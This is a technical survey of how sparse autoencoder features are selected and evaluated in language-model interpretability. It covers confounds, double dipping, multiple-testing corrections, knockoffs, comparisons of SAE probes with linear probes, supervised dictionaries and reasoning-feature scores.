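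For the next control, the researchers trained classifiers to predict failure, some on SAE features and one on the 768 raw activations, a common baseline for SAEs. They used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the prompts into five parts and tests on each part once after training on the other four.

| Input to the classifier | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Feature 17,491 alone | 0.839 |
| Top 5 features | 0.838 |
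| Top 10 features | 0.837 |
| Top 20 features | 0.872 |
| Top 50 features | 0.920 |
| Top 100 features | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 features | 0.933 |
| Raw activations | 0.929 |

The SAE made the signal easier to name but did not improve prediction. The table is also consistent with the leading features duplicating one another, since the second to tenth features add nothing to the first. A rule that predicts failure whenever the prompt contains "the keys" would have an AUC of 0.838 on the 300 prompts, so feature 17,491 offers essentially no information beyond the phrase.

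Finally, they repeated the whole procedure on sets of prompts generated from five random seeds, including the original one. The failure rate on "the keys" ranged from 75.0% to 93.3%, with a mean of 85.2%. The original set had the highest rate, so the mean is a better estimate of the effect.

Feature 17,491 ranked first only in the original set. Feature 7,536 ranked first twice, and features 10,960 and 19,149 once each. Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that the effect of the phrase is robust but that its attribution to one feature is not. That is fair, but the other three features had ranked second, fifth and third in the original set, with d values within 0.15 of the highest. A near tie between features for the same phrase would produce these changes in rank.

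None of the five sets could reveal the confound on its own, because they all used the same templates and objects. The researchers found it by looking at where the feature fired and splitting the results by object. On the 255 prompts without "the keys", the number of significant features fell from 146 to 5, and the largest d was about 1.40. Part of this drop comes from lower statistical power, since only 19 failures were left, but it suggests that the phrase accounted for many of the original 146.

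The same caution applies to features that fire more on successes. Feature 10,036, labeled as relating to giving and offering, had a d of −1.01. Moghadasi and Ghaderi tentatively suggest that it may reflect the mechanism that solves the task, but the difference was not significant after correction once they removed the "keys" prompts.

### Choosing features before cross-validation

The figures for the top features in the table have another problem. Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe a fixed set of features ranked by d and don't mention re-ranking them within each round of cross-validation, so the ranking appears to have used all 300 prompts, including those that later served as test data.

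The highest values of d are partly due to chance, and if the ranking included the test prompts, the same chance effects inflate the test results.

In a hypothetical extreme case, all 24,576 features are independent noise. Across 300 prompts with 61 failures, the 100 features that differ most between failures and successes would still differ by about 0.45 standard deviations on average. Their sum, with the sign reversed for features that are higher on successes, would separate the two groups with an AUC above 0.99. Cross-validation wouldn't reveal the error, because the chance differences are present in the test parts too. On new prompts, the AUC would be 0.5.

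The inflation in the GPT-2 study is probably much smaller. The "keys" features lead by so much that almost any ranking would include them, so the AUC of 0.839 is fairly reliable. The results for the top 50 and top 100 could be inflated more because those sets include weaker features. The figures for all features and for raw activations involve no selection, so they aren't inflated in this way. The error therefore favours the selected SAE features, and correcting it would, if anything, strengthen the conclusion that they predict no better than raw activations.

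This error has a long history in other fields. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call it "double dipping", the use of the same data both to choose what to analyse and to analyse it. In one demonstration, they used all their brain-scan data to choose voxels, the small volumes that make up a scan. They then split the data into training and test halves and tried to predict which task people were doing and what kind of object they saw.

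Both predictions were more than 90% accurate, but random numbers put through the same circular analysis gave equivalent results. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues chose the voxels with independent data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% but stayed significantly above chance.

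A strict threshold during selection doesn't solve this. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. They located the region by comparing A with D, with a proper correction for multiple tests, and then compared A with B in the same data. The difference was significant at the 0.05 level in 20 of 100 simulations, when a valid test would give about 5. They also reviewed 134 brain-imaging papers from five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 42% of them, though they didn't think all of those papers' main claims were wrong.

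The size of the bias varies widely. *Molecular signatures from omics data* warns that choosing features on all samples can give perfect scores even when the labels are random. In *Smoking-Stratified Signal Decomposition and Feature Selection for Never-Smoker Cancer Classification*, a recent study of blood chemistry and cancer, the mean AUC fell only from 0.910 to 0.901 when features were selected inside each round. In both cases, the remedy is to rank the features again in every round, using only that round's training data.

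### Chance findings among 24,576 tests

The scale of the multiple testing problem is easy to calculate for this search. If no feature has anything to do with failure and a researcher accepts every p-value below 0.05, the expected number of false positives is

24,576 × 0.05 ≈ 1,229

In practice the number would be lower, because a feature that is inactive on all the prompts can't differ between groups. Correlations between features don't change the expected number of false positives, but they make false positives cluster, so one search may find very few and another several thousand.

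In a well-known 2009 demonstration, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found voxels that seemed to respond to the photographs. They had tested a great many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with 300 film-review sentences and a language model with random weights. Uncorrected tests still found parts of the model's activations that correlated with sentiment.

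The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Holm's version is slightly less strict and gives the same protection. With m tests, it works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value that is too large, and accept only the features before it.

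If each p-value is valid, the chance of accepting even one false positive is then at most 5%, no matter how the features are correlated. With 24,576 features, the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.000002 to pass. Feature 17,491 had a corrected p-value below 10⁻¹⁰.

Researchers who want a longer list of candidates often control the false discovery rate instead. This is the expected share of false positives among the accepted features:

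FDR = average of (false positives / accepted features)

The share counts as zero if the search accepts nothing. The usual method, from Benjamini and Hochberg, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/m, where q is the rate the researcher will tolerate. It then accepts the k features with the smallest p-values. If q is 0.1 and the search accepts 146 features, roughly 15 of them could be false.

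Moghadasi and Ghaderi chose Holm's method because a person would read and interpret every significant feature. This is sensible because people can easily invent an explanation for a false positive. For a first screening followed by stronger tests, controlling the false discovery rate may be better, since it misses fewer real features.

### Confirmation on held-out data

Researchers can also take the best-scoring feature from a search and test only that feature on held-out data. This second test involves one feature, so it needs no correction for the thousands tested in the search.

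Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogEEGAgent*, compared such rules on recordings of electrical brain activity from 20 people. Each search chose among 9 or 12 analyses. They measured false positives by shuffling the labels so that there was nothing to find, and detection by adding an artificial effect of known size.

| Rule | False positives | Detection of an effect of d = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
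| Accept the best uncorrected p-value | 16.5% | 95.2% |
| Bonferroni | 2.0% | 82.2% |
| Max-T | 5.1% | 89.9% |
| Held-out confirmation | 4.9% | 67.9% |

Max-T shuffles the labels many times, records the largest t from each shuffled search, and checks whether the largest t with the real labels exceeds nearly all of them. It accounts for overlap between the candidates, while Bonferroni ignores this and is stricter than necessary. SAE features overlap too, so max-T should suit them.

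Held-out confirmation had the right rate of false positives but missed more real effects, because each stage used only half the data. Hou and colleagues prefer max-T when a program can repeat the entire search, and held-out data when the search history can't be trusted. Much work on SAE features has an unreliable search history, because researchers try several layers, prompts and ways of pooling without recording every choice, and a formula can't correct for unrecorded choices.

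### Why the "keys" feature passed

Feature 17,491 would have passed any of these tests. Its activations did differ between failures and successes, and the five sets of prompts suggest that they would differ again in new sets. Correction protects against differences that arise by chance, but this one came from the phrase "the keys", so collecting more prompts from the same templates would only have made the p-value smaller.

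*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same distinction in general terms, separating estimation errors, such as a missing correction, from cases in which a researcher measures one quantity and makes a claim about another. Moghadasi and Ghaderi measured whether activation differed between two groups of prompts, but their initial explanation was about why the failures occurred.

Ruling out a confound requires different data. A program wrote these prompts, so it could also produce the same sentence with each of the eight objects, keeping the names and places fixed. Any change in the failure rate would then be due to the object. Testing whether the feature does more than detect the phrase is harder, because in the 300 prompts the feature was active exactly when the phrase was present. That test would require intervening on the feature, or using prompts that activate it without the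 word "keys".

### The knockoff method

Testing features one at a time also doesn't identify duplicates. If ten features respond to "the keys", all ten pass, and the results don't show that they carry the same information. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) develops a method that instead tests whether a variable adds information about the outcome beyond all the other variables. It controls the false discovery rate without calculating p-values.

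Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied the method to SAE features for sentiment. The procedure compares every feature with an artificial copy called a knockoff:

1. Generate a knockoff for each feature, without using the labels. The knockoffs have the same correlations with one another as the real features have, and each knockoff has the same correlations with the other real features as its original.
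2. Train one classifier on the features and knockoffs together. Enkhbayar used logistic regression with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero.
3. For each feature, calculate W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|.
4. Find the smallest threshold t for which (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) is at most q, and select the features with W ≥ t.

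If a feature adds nothing, its knockoff is just as useful to the classifier, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many large positive values are due to luck.

Enkhbayar used 4,096 film-review sentences and an SAE with 32,768 features, trained on the small model Pythia-70M. Estimating the correlations requires more sentences than features, so he kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation. This step didn't use the sentiment labels, so it isn't circular. With q = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and the method selected 129 features. The formula implies that at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or lower.

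### Whether the other features are noise

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The method doesn't support the claim about the 75%, because it limits the share of selected features that are false but not the number of real features it misses.

The study's figures suggest that a few dozen of the rejected features may be informative. W was positive for 332 features and zero or negative for 180. Features that add nothing should split about evenly between positive and negative, so roughly 150 of the 512 seem to carry some signal of their own. If a tenth of the selected features are false positives, the selected set should contain about 116 of these. This estimate is rough, and the difference between 150 and 116 could be due to chance.

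A bigger problem is that a feature can "add nothing" and still be related to the outcome. *Knockoffs with Side Information* (2020) defines a variable as null if the outcome doesn't depend on it once all the other variables are known. If two features fire on exactly the same angry words, neither adds anything to the other, so both are null even though both track sentiment. Feature splitting and overlap are common in SAEs, so many rejected features may be redundant rather than noisy. A researcher looking for every feature related to a pattern would want to keep them.

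The 25% also applies only to the 512 most active features. Ranking by average activation tends to leave out features that fire rarely, which could include very specific features for praise or disgust.

Enkhbayar reports that the mean W of the selected features was 5.4 times the mean size of W among the rejected ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because he selected the features for their high W. If the 512 values were random draws from a normal distribution, taking the top quarter would already give a ratio of about 2.

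He also describes features with strongly negative values as misleading for the task. But the method sets its threshold by assuming that such values arise by chance among null features.

The reported accuracy of 77.4% doesn't help much either, because it was measured on the classifier's training sentences. The study attributes this figure to a classifier that used only the selected features in one place, and to one that used all 512 features and their knockoffs in another. Accuracy on held-out sentences would show how much sentiment information the 129 features contain.

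Even the limit on false selections is less certain than Enkhbayar suggests. The 10% rate is an average over repeated experiments, so more than 10% of these 129 features could be false. That average is also guaranteed only if the distribution of the features is known. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a normal (Gaussian) distribution, which he acknowledges is a substitute for the real one, although he also writes that the approach doesn't assume normality.

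SAE activations are far from normally distributed. They are never negative, and most features are exactly zero on most tokens, while a Gaussian knockoff takes a different value on every sentence and can fall below zero. The method requires a real feature and its knockoff to be interchangeable, and these are not. Candès and colleagues found some evidence that the method tolerates errors in the assumed distribution, but it is an open question whether it tolerates errors this large. A researcher could test this by inventing labels that depend on a known set of SAE features, running the whole procedure on them, and counting how many of the selected features lie outside that set.

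## Selected features against supervised classifiers on labelled datasets

A researcher who has labelled examples of a pattern can train a probe on the model's activations instead of using an SAE. Raw activations predicted GPT-2's failures about as well as thousands of SAE features, and probes beat the best SAE features on the first-letter task, but each comparison covered only one kind of task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared the two approaches on 113 labelled datasets, including under conditions where they expected SAEs to help.

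### The comparison on 113 datasets

Each dataset consists of texts labelled with the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball, whether a tweet expresses happiness, or whether a headline appeared on the front page. The researchers ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B and recorded the activation vector at the last token, which comes after all the relevant information. They used layer 20, where ordinary probes did best.

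To build an SAE probe, they ranked the features by the absolute difference in mean activation between positive and negative training texts, kept the top 16 or 128, and trained a logistic regression on them. They used SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features, choosing the highest available L0 for each size. A higher L0 gave better probes, while the number of features hardly mattered.

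The competing methods were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, a small neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. All five took the raw activations as input.

With so many methods, picking the winner by its test score would reward luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imagined a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one with the highest AUC on validation data, and only then looks at the test data. They call this the "quiver of arrows", and measure the value of SAEs as

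gain = test AUC of the method chosen with SAE probes available − test AUC of the method chosen without them

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, this procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. This is unsurprising because an SAE loses some of the information in the activations, and an ordinary probe with plenty of data can find a good direction without an SAE.

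### Scarce, unbalanced, noisy and shifted data

SAE probes have a better chance against ordinary probes when the data are poor. An ordinary probe must learn thousands of weights from the available examples, while an SAE probe learns at most 128, on features that may already resemble the concept. The researchers tested four such conditions.

| Condition | What they varied | Result for SAE probes |
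|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | Positives made up 5% to 95% of the examples | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Noisy labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No better than logistic regression |
| Shifted data | Test texts translated or otherwise altered, on eight datasets | Often worse than logistic regression |

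In the last two conditions, validation performance is a poor predictor of test performance, so the researchers compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe.

Adding several SAE probes to the quiver creates more chances to pick a method that did well on the validation data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and report that the best SAE probe also lost to the best baseline when they compared the two directly. They repeated all but the shifted-data experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, with similar results.

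The failures on shifted data are the most informative about individual features. One dataset labels texts by whether they contain the phrase "living room". A feature labelled as mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on the English texts but 0.64 on French translations. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and completely inactive on the French one. The feature detects an English phrase, but the English test set couldn't distinguish this from detecting the idea of a living room.

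They first suspected that the SAE probes relied on irrelevant features. To test this, they asked a language model to rank each probe's eight features by how relevant their labels were, then removed the least relevant. This raised the AUC on two of three datasets, by 0.024 and 0.052, but recovered only a small part of the AUC lost to the shift.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a more practical task. SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in user prompts that differed from the training data. Partly because of this, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that SAEs and linear probes both fail on new combinations of concepts, and attributes part of the SAE's failure to its encoder, which computes every activation in a single pass. This only approximates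 the best sparse combination of features, and the error is largest when features are correlated or hierarchical.

### Whether a perfect SAE would win

A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a LessWrong post about the study, reasonably objected that even an ideal SAE, with one clean feature for everything the model represents, might lose this comparison, because people's labels needn't correspond to the model's own features. The commenter also thought it unfair to use one layer for every dataset, because a model might represent a concept with a few features at another layer, and an ordinary probe can compensate for a badly chosen layer by combining many weak signals. Someone who replied agreed that this favours probes somewhat but doubted that it made much difference.

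Artificial data can show whether an SAE scores poorly because it was badly trained or because its features don't match the labelled concepts, since the true features are known. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), the labels record exactly when each true feature is present. Linear probes reached a mean F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE design. The test involves no human concepts, so the gap comes mostly from what the SAE failed to learn. However, the probes had labels for a very large number of activations, and that many are rarely available for real patterns.

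### Stronger baselines and pooling

Some earlier studies had found an advantage for SAE probes. One from Anthropic, on a single dataset, took each feature's maximum over all the tokens in a text. Its baseline used the maximum of each number in the raw activation vector, which is a weak comparison because those numbers seldom mean anything on their own.

When Kantamneni and colleagues pooled SAE features in this way and compared them with probes on the last token, the share of datasets on which SAEs won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the ordinary probe a better way to use the whole text. If xₜ is the activation vector at token t, the probe computes

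score = Σₜ αₜ(xₜ·v), where αₜ = exp(xₜ·q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ·q)

Both vectors are learned during training. The vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and v determines what counts as evidence for the pattern. When this probe was added to the comparison, the SAE's share of wins fell to 8.7%. The experiment used a random sample of about half the datasets, so the drop reflects only a few datasets.

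Pooling is unlikely to explain every disagreement between studies. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that the studies also use different features, classifiers and baselines, so positive and negative results need not conflict. Still, the choice of baseline has a large effect here. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that they wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines, but that promising results kept disappearing once they worked hard on those baselines.

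### When a feature disagrees with the labels

A low score can also mean that the labels are wrong. In CoLA, a standard dataset of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, a feature from the SAE with 1 million features seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, with an AUC of 0.76. Some of the sentences it fired on were labelled grammatical but were plainly ungrammatical, such as "He will can go".

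To estimate how many labels were wrong, Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models label 1,000 of the sentences and took the majority vote, which differed from the original label for 25% of them. In an earlier check, native English speakers had disagreed with 13% of the labels.

Measured against the vote, the single feature, a 128-feature SAE probe, logistic regression and the original labels all had about the same accuracy. On the sentences where the vote contradicted the label, the single feature did best and logistic regression did considerably worse. This follows partly from how these sentences were selected, though the paper calls it remarkable. The original labels score zero on them by definition, so a classifier that has learned the labels well will do badly, while random guessing would get about half right. If the feature matched logistic regression overall but beat it here,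 it must have done worse than logistic regression on the sentences where the vote agreed with the label.

The vote is also a doubtful standard. The feature fired strongly on "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", and the language models also classified it as ungrammatical. But the sentence is grammatical, with a slightly literary word order, as in "she said she would win, and win she did". Two of the five sentences the paper lists as the feature's strongest disagreements with the labels have this form. The feature may therefore respond to unusual word order as well as to errors, and the true share of wrong labels is probably below 25%. Settling this would require blind labels from people who know English grammar well.

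In other datasets, the labels were right but the texts contained a confound. A feature that fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82. The researchers found that the last token was more often a full stop in ChatGPT's texts and a space in the human ones. Another feature had an AUC of about 0.99 on three categories of news story, which the study attributes to text length.

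Ordinary probes could also find these problems. Logistic regression picked out similar mislabelled sentences in CoLA, and when the researchers ran the ChatGPT classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most to punctuation. Kantamneni and Engels still found the SAE much more convenient because tools such as Neuronpedia already existed. They also suspect that their method with ordinary probes would miss a misleading cue that ranked only second or third in importance, because a single classifier mixes all its cues.

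### A practical success and newer results

The clearest counterexample is *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), from Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools. It describes a system that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent. For privacy reasons, Goodfire trained its classifiers on artificial messages, then tested them on real ones in English and Japanese. Probes on SAE features found more of the personal information in the real messages than probes on raw activations did, including those with learned attention. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, put the SAE probes into use.

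Goodfire suggests several reasons for the difference from earlier work. The shift from artificial to real messages may have been larger, and the task was to classify each token rather than a whole text. The SAE also had only 32,768 features, which may have reduced feature splitting. Much of the data was in Japanese, and in a separate test on artificial messages, SAE probes had no advantage on English-only data.

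Goodfire is evaluating its own product on one task, but it also reports an unfavourable comparison. A smaller language model fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probes at finding the exact extent of each item and beat them when a partial match was enough. Goodfire argues that probes are still cheaper to extend because many probes can share one model and one SAE.

Newer SAEs have improved results on the 113 datasets little, if at all. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs and found that newer ones did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that clearly outperforms other SAEs on the probing tasks in *SAEBench*, but only marginally on the 113 datasets. A design that does better on one benchmark may therefore be no better at detecting a new pattern.

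Probes have also become easier to train for rare patterns. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained several kinds of probe, including SAE probes, on 1 to 10 examples of spam. The five best probes had an average AUC 0.045 higher when trained with 1,750 ordinary emails as negatives than when trained with an equal number of negatives and positives. Ordinary text is nearly always plentiful, so a shortage of positive examples is a weaker reason to use SAEs than it seems.

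### A dictionary built from known attributes

A probe tests whether activations contain a pattern, but not whether an SAE has divided them up usefully. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) tests this by comparing SAEs with a dictionary built by hand. The paper uses the indirect object task because earlier work had identified the information that GPT-2 small uses to solve it.

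That information consists of the indirect object (for example, Anna), the repeated name (for example, Tom) and the order in which the names appear. For every possible value of these attributes, the researchers computed a feature by averaging:

u(object = Anna) = mean activation on prompts where the object is Anna − mean activation on all prompts

They then approximated the activation on each prompt with just three features:

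x̂ = mean activation on all prompts + u(object) + u(repeated name) + u(order)

Simple averages work here because the attributes vary independently in the prompts. If they didn't, the average for one attribute would partly reflect another, and Makelov and colleagues recommend linear regression in such cases.

The tests cover approximation, control and interpretability. For approximation, the researchers replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions and checked whether it could still do the task. They also removed the reconstructions and checked whether it failed. For control, they edited one attribute, for example by changing Anna to Maria:

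x′ = x − u(object = Anna) + u(object = Maria)

They compared the model's answer with the one it gave when they inserted the activation from a prompt that really contained Maria. With the supervised dictionary, the two answers agreed more than 80% of the time.

The researchers trained SAEs on the same parts of the model, some using the task's prompts and others using ordinary web text. The SAEs trained on the task's prompts gave a significantly worse approximation than the supervised dictionary, though not a disastrous one, and those trained on web text did worse still.

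To test control, an algorithm chose which SAE features to remove and add on each prompt to bring the activation as close as possible to the target. The choice didn't depend on what the features seemed to mean, so a bad label couldn't cause a failure. With the task-trained SAEs, changing up to six features could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object. With SAEs trained on web text, it often took 32 or more changes to have a noticeable effect. The web-text SAEs did no better than task-trained SAEs whose feature directions were random and fixed.

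The SAEs did better on interpretability. Many features had a high F1 for some description, and removing the features with an F1 of at least 0.6, or keeping only those, often had much of the expected effect on the model's performance. However, high scores were easier to reach because a description could cover a group of up to 10 names, or 30 for the SAEs trained on web text, and each feature received the best-fitting description from a long list.

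Makelov and colleagues also found that an SAE can miss a pattern that the model uses. In one attention head, the indirect object and the repeated name affected the answer about equally, but the SAEs learned many features for individual indirect objects and few for repeated names. The supervised features for indirect objects were slightly longer vectors. When the researchers shrank the indirect-object part of the activations, the SAEs learned more features for repeated names, and the number grew as they shrank it further. They call this effect feature occlusion. Because of it, failing to find a feature for a pattern is poor evidence that the model doesn't represent the pattern.

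These SAEs date from 2024, and the researchers didn't tune them exhaustively, so better ones might come closer to the supervised dictionary. The method's main limitation is that someone must already know which attributes the model uses. *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) extends this kind of test to larger models and SAEs. It automatically finds where a model represents a task's attributes and computes the reference features there.

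### The case for discovery

Defenders of SAEs reply that these comparisons test the wrong use. In a position paper now titled *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) distinguish tasks where the researcher supplies the concept, such as detecting basketball players, from tasks where the researcher is trying to find the concept, such as learning what makes people click on a headline. A probe needs labels for a concept that someone has already thought of, while an SAE provides thousands of candidates to search.

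They describe a method for generating such hypotheses that trains an SAE on numerical representations of texts, selects the features that best predict an outcome such as clicks, and has a language model describe them. Peng and colleagues report that this produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word counts or prompting a language model, and that human raters found them more helpful. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adds a way to account for known confounds during feature selection. A study of headlines could use it to look for features that predict clicks among stories on the same subject.

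An unreliable feature can still lead to a correct discovery. Suppose a feature suggests that headlines about protests get more clicks, but it misses half of those headlines. Researchers can label every headline for protests directly and test the hypothesis on those labels, without using the feature again. If they used the feature as a detector instead, it would keep missing protest headlines for as long as it was in use.

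This protects against false discoveries but not missed ones. If absorption or occlusion leaves a pattern without a good feature, the search may never find the pattern, and checking what the search did find won't reveal the omission.

### Hypotheses from collections of text

The data-analysis toolkit by Jiang and colleagues is a good test of the case for discovery. It passes texts through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and records which of about 61,500 labelled SAE features fire anywhere in each text. To find what distinguishes one collection from several others, it calculates for each feature

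difference = share of texts with the feature in the target collection − highest such share in any other collection

A language model then relabels the 200 features with the largest differences and summarises them as at most ten hypotheses. Another model judges whether each text has the proposed property, so the final frequencies don't depend on the SAE. The texts can come from any model or from people, because the hypotheses describe the texts, not the internals of the model reading them.

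Jiang and colleagues first tried collections with known differences: films of different genres and answers written in different tones. GPT-5 compared the top five features with the true difference, giving 1 for the same property, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. The averages were 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. The scores are encouraging, but some matches are indirect. For an "organized" tone, one top feature was labelled "Q/A transition points in educational content", and few people would have guessed the tone from that label.

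They then compared Grok-4's answers to 1,000 chat prompts with those of nine other leading models. According to the judge, Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often and invited further interaction 46 points more often. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance, even after a search through thousands of features. On average, the SAE's hypotheses described larger differences than those from two methods that used only language models and cost 2 to 8 times as much. But the judge was a language model too, and it apparently assessed the same answers that had suggested the hypotheses. New prompts and some human labels would make the results more convincing.

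The best-supported discovery concerns Tulu-3, an open model whose training data are public. In a sample of 10,000 training examples, SAE features for maths, lists and mathematical formatting in the prompts tended to occur together with a feature for "hope" in the responses. The responses contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". To test this pattern without relying on SAE features, the researchers wrote new prompts that varied five properties. They found that Tulu-3 tended to produce the phrase when a problem had several parts and involved a character, sometimes even in coding questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained from the same base model, never produced it.

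The toolkit also generally matched or beat standard search methods at finding texts that fit a concept known in advance, given queries such as "model stuck in repetitive loop". It looks for features whose labels are similar to the query and ranks texts by how strongly those features fire. For this query, a standard method returned a text about repetitive loops, while the SAE returned a text that actually repeated itself. There were no labelled examples to train a probe on. Whether labelled examples exist may therefore be a better guide to when SAEs are useful than whether the concept is already known.

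## Reasoning features chosen by a list of words

Reasoning is hard to label token by token, so researchers looking for reasoning features often have no labels to train a probe on or score a feature against. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) used ten words in place of such labels.

They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, meaning it writes a long chain of thought, called a trace, before it answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made it by training the open model Llama-3.1-8B on traces from the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

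In reasoning traces, words like "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" often appear where the model doubts a step, tries another method or goes back to check. Galichin and colleagues argue that these words mark moments when the model is reasoning internally, so features active around them should take part in that reasoning. If so, amplifying these features should make the model reason more and answer better, and a model without reasoning training should lack them. The researchers report evidence for both predictions.

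### Choosing the words

The researchers started from OpenThoughts-114k, a public collection of problems in maths, science, code and puzzles. For the same problems, they compared DeepSeek-R1's traces with reference solutions and calculated for each word

difference = frequency in the traces − frequency in the reference solutions

The researchers kept the words with the largest differences, stopping where the differences level off, and removed words that are very common in Google's collection of digitised books. They picked ten of the remaining words by judgement. Some appear in studies of how pupils reason aloud in class, and others stood out when the researchers read the traces.

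The reference solutions also reason step by step, so the comparison is between thinking aloud and a finished write-up, rather than between text with reasoning and text without it. A word like "therefore" is unlikely to make the list, because a careful solution needs it too.

Some independent evidence supports the premise that the words matter. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracked how probable the model's answer was at each point in a trace and found that many uses of "wait" fall near a jump in that probability. Before the jump, the word usually extends or reconsiders the argument, while after it the model has typically reached its solution and is checking or restating it. A feature tied to the word would therefore mix these two uses.

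The list also leaves out much of what happens in a trace. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) sorts sentences from traces into categories without starting from a word list. One category is sudden re-evaluation, which typically begins with "Wait, but" or "hold on". Another is restating the problem, which doesn't require any words of doubt.

### ReasonScore

Galichin and colleagues trained an SAE with 65,536 features on the output of layer 19, using a billion tokens, half from ordinary chats and half from reasoning data. To rank the features, they devised a measure called ReasonScore and computed it on 10 million tokens from OpenThoughts-114k.

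The score divides these tokens into two groups. N contains every token from two before a listed word to three after it, and E contains the rest. The window includes neighboring tokens because a feature involved in reasoning should also be active just before and after a turning point.

Let μᵢ(N) and μᵢ(E) be feature i's mean activation in each group. Then

ReasonScoreᵢ = (μᵢ(N) / Σⱼ μⱼ(N)) · Hᵢ^α − μᵢ(E) / Σⱼ μⱼ(E)

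The sums run over all 65,536 features. The first fraction is feature i's share of the SAE's total activity near the listed words, and the last is its share elsewhere. Subtracting the second share from the first gives higher scores to features whose activity is concentrated near those words.

The factor Hᵢ favours features that are active around many of the words. For each word r, let pᵢ(r) be the feature's mean activation in the windows around r, divided by the sum of these means over all ten words. Then

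Hᵢ = −(1 / log 10) · Σᵣ pᵢ(r) log pᵢ(r)

This is the entropy of the feature's activity over the ten words, scaled between 0 and 1. The exponent α sets how much the entropy counts, and the researchers chose 0.7 as a reasonable default.

In an invented example, three features each account for 0.20% of the activity near the ten listed words and 0.01% of the activity elsewhere. Among the listed words, the first feature fires only around "wait", so its p is 1 for that word and 0 for the others, and H = 0. The second fires equally around two words, which gives H = log 2 / log 10 ≈ 0.30. The third fires equally around all ten, so each p is 0.1 and H = 1.

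| Invented feature | H | H^0.7 | ReasonScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires around one word | 0 | 0 | −0.01% |
| Fires around two words | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.08% |
| Fires around all ten words | 1 | 1 | 0.19% |

The entropy factor therefore screens out a feature that responds only to "wait", though imperfectly. In "Wait, maybe", the word "wait" falls inside the window for "maybe", so the feature gets some credit for "maybe" too. The factor also does not screen out a feature that responds to something accompanying all ten words, such as the comma after a word that opens a sentence.

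If a feature has the same share of activity near the words as elsewhere, the two fractions are equal, and the score can't be positive because Hᵢ^α is at most 1. A feature that tracked deduction steadily throughout a trace would therefore rank below one that fires on hesitation.

### From 65,536 features to 46

The researchers kept the top 0.3% of features by ReasonScore, about 200, and read examples of each one's activations from a subset of OpenThoughts-114k. They also looked at which next tokens each feature makes more or less likely. A feature passed if it met three criteria:

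1. When the feature is active, the relevant concept is reliably present in the text.
2. The feature fires in a variety of reasoning tasks.
3. The feature affects the scores of output tokens that correspond to reasoning.

Forty-six features passed, and the researchers sorted the behaviors they saw into uncertainty, exploration and reflection. For example, feature 61104 fires where the model's text expresses uncertainty, and feature 4395 fires where the text returns to an earlier step.

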